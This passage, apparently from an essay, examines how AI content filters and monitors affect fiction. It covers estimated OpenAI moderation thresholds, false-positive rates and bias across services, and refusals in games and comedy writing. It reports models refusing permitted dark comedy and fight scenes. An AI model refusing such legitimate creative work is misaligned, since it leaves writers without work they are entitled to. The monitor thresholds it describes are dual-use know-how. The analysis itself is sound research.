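The animated shows included *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*, and their scripts scored high for harassment. Romance may have been flagged less often only because GPT avoided writing anything sexual. The five shows with the largest share of flagged scripts were *Game of Thrones* and four superhero series. The writer of the collar scene in AI Studio was therefore working in a genre that another company's earlier filter had also flagged often.

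The team estimated OpenAI's thresholds by comparing thousands of results. The service flagged violence above a score of about 0.62, sexual content above 0.53 and harassment above 0.42. A scene that scored 0.5 in all three categories would have been flagged only for harassment. OpenAI replaced this version a few weeks after the audit, and the team's first tests of the new one suggested major changes, so none of these figures describes OpenAI's current filters.

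Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested the replacement and four other services. They used about 575,000 texts, including some 6,000 film plots and 23,000 summaries of television episodes. For the films and episodes, they used age ratings to decide what a filter should allow. These are the false-positive rates for the three services that gave a yes-or-no verdict:

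- OpenAI's moderation service: 19%
- Llama Guard, an open model from Meta: 20%
- Claude 3 Haiku, with a moderation prompt that Anthropic had published: 30%

The last of these is an ordinary chatbot model instructed to act as a moderator, so the 30% rate doesn't measure how Anthropic's constitutional classifiers perform. None of the three rates is specific to fiction. About 95% of the texts were short items such as online comments, and the services judged the longer texts, mostly plots and summaries, more accurately than the comments.

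Anigboro and colleagues also found that the number of words had very little effect on mistakes, which is a good reason not to assume that length causes trouble for every filter. The result is only limited evidence against the argument that long answers give a monitor more chances to make a mistake. The longest group of texts in the study averaged 867 words, and the services scored finished texts, whereas a streaming monitor can stop a chapter at any point.

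The study mainly examined whose stories the services wrongly flag. In the part of the data that consists mostly of plots and summaries, three of the five services did worst on texts about non-Christian religions. OpenAI's did worst on texts about men, which it wrongly flagged 6.4 times as often as texts in general. That figure is less reliable than the others because the study's method of identifying texts about men was less accurate than for other groups. Still, an average rate can hide a difference in how often a service wrongly flags two equally violent family sagas, one about a Christian family and the other about a Hindu family.

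### Games, comedy and tests from 2026

Interruptions may harm interactive stories more than chapters, because the player is waiting for the next turn. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) describes software in which a language model plays the game master, who tells the story and decides what happens. In user tests, content filters on OpenAI's developer service significantly affected some players, especially during fights. As part of a remedy, the paper suggests safeguards designed for the game's themes and audience.

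An external filter may not have caused this. When Mahomed and colleagues used OpenAI's developer service in 2023, it always returned an answer, even if the moderation service flagged it. If that was still true when the players tried the game, the model itself was probably refusing to describe the fights. The player sees the fight stop either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix it.

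AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a language model continues whatever the player types, is an earlier case. Its 2021 filter is often cited as an example of moderation that hurt people's stories. According to *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI*, the game's filters were meant to prevent harmful output but also restricted common fantasy elements. This secondhand account supports the claim that a filter disrupted players' stories, but it includes no numbers on how many players lost a story or how often the filter was wrong.

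Comedians who had tried writing with language models made similar complaints in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024). They said that moderation reduced their control over the work and made some subjects hard to write about. One argued that "A writer is going to moderate themselves", since they can leave out what they don't like. Another, who writes dark material, couldn't get any from the model because it seemed to treat the request as a sign that the comedian was suicidal. That sounds like a refusal by the model itself, which a better output classifier wouldn't have prevented.

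*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) is the largest test from 2026 that touches on literature. It asked six models about 400 books, half of which had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries, often over sexual content or LGBTQ+ themes. The models refused in only 30 of 40,800 cases (0.07%), though they added warnings more often for the challenged books, by 8 to 15 percentage points. This is good evidence that current models will discuss controversial novels, but weaker evidence that they will write such fiction, because explaining why people objected to a sex scene is much less explicit than writing one. The study also counted refusals by automatic keyword matching and didn't measure external filters.

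A brief search found no study that tests a streaming classifier on novels, fan fiction or long role-play. One may exist, perhaps inside a company that runs such a filter.

### Do external monitors help or hurt fiction?

An external filter could, in principle, be good for fiction. If it reliably blocks usable recipes for poison, the company has less need to train its model to avoid writing about poisonings. The model could then let a character poison her brother's murderer in as much detail as the plot needs, and the filter would block the text only if it contained real instructions.

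The script audit gives this argument some support, because it suggests what happens when caution is built into the model instead. The moderation service flagged the most detailed plot summaries more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, probably because GPT-4 left things out. Some of its answers also included explicit refusals. Mahomed and colleagues worry that moving moderation into the model entrenches censorship further. A writer can see that a filter has stopped a chapter, but may never notice that the model has left out a murder.

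But the argument depends on companies giving the model more freedom once they have a filter, and there is little evidence on whether they do. In 2023, OpenAI's users had both a cautious model and a broad filter, so the filter added to the restrictions. The 0.07% refusal rate for discussing books would fit a trend towards freer models, but the study doesn't compare models with and without filters. A company could test the idea by giving the same story prompts to a model before and after relaxing its training and adding a narrow filter.

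The opposing view, that any monitor that doesn't understand context burdens legitimate writers, seems right for broad filters. A service that flags half of the TV-PG scripts it checks would be useless for deciding automatically when to cut off a drama, though its scores might be useful for other purposes. The reports from games also support this view, but they are less certain.

Narrow filters won't block every long novel. Anthropic's January system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, and most novels contain little that a weapons filter should flag. The blocks fall on a small group, such as people writing technical thrillers, for whom they could be a serious problem. Some of these blocks may be worth accepting, because correct synthesis instructions are dangerous in a novel too, and a thriller can usually do without them. That reasoning doesn't justify blocking a scene that only mentions a virus.

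Anthropic acknowledges in its developer documentation that harmless work can trigger its filters, including the one labeled "general_harms". It reports low false-positive rates for some areas but gives no rates for general harms or cybersecurity, the two categories most likely to matter for a violent family novel or a hacking thriller. Novelists therefore can't tell from Anthropic's figures whether false alarms are common in those categories.

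OpenAI, Microsoft and Google leave more of the decision to developers, so a company that builds a writing app for adults can allow the fight scenes that a homework app would block. This makes sense for violence and sex, where the right threshold depends on the audience. But it helps novelists only if they use an app whose developer allows such scenes, because people who write in a general chat app usually can't change the threshold.
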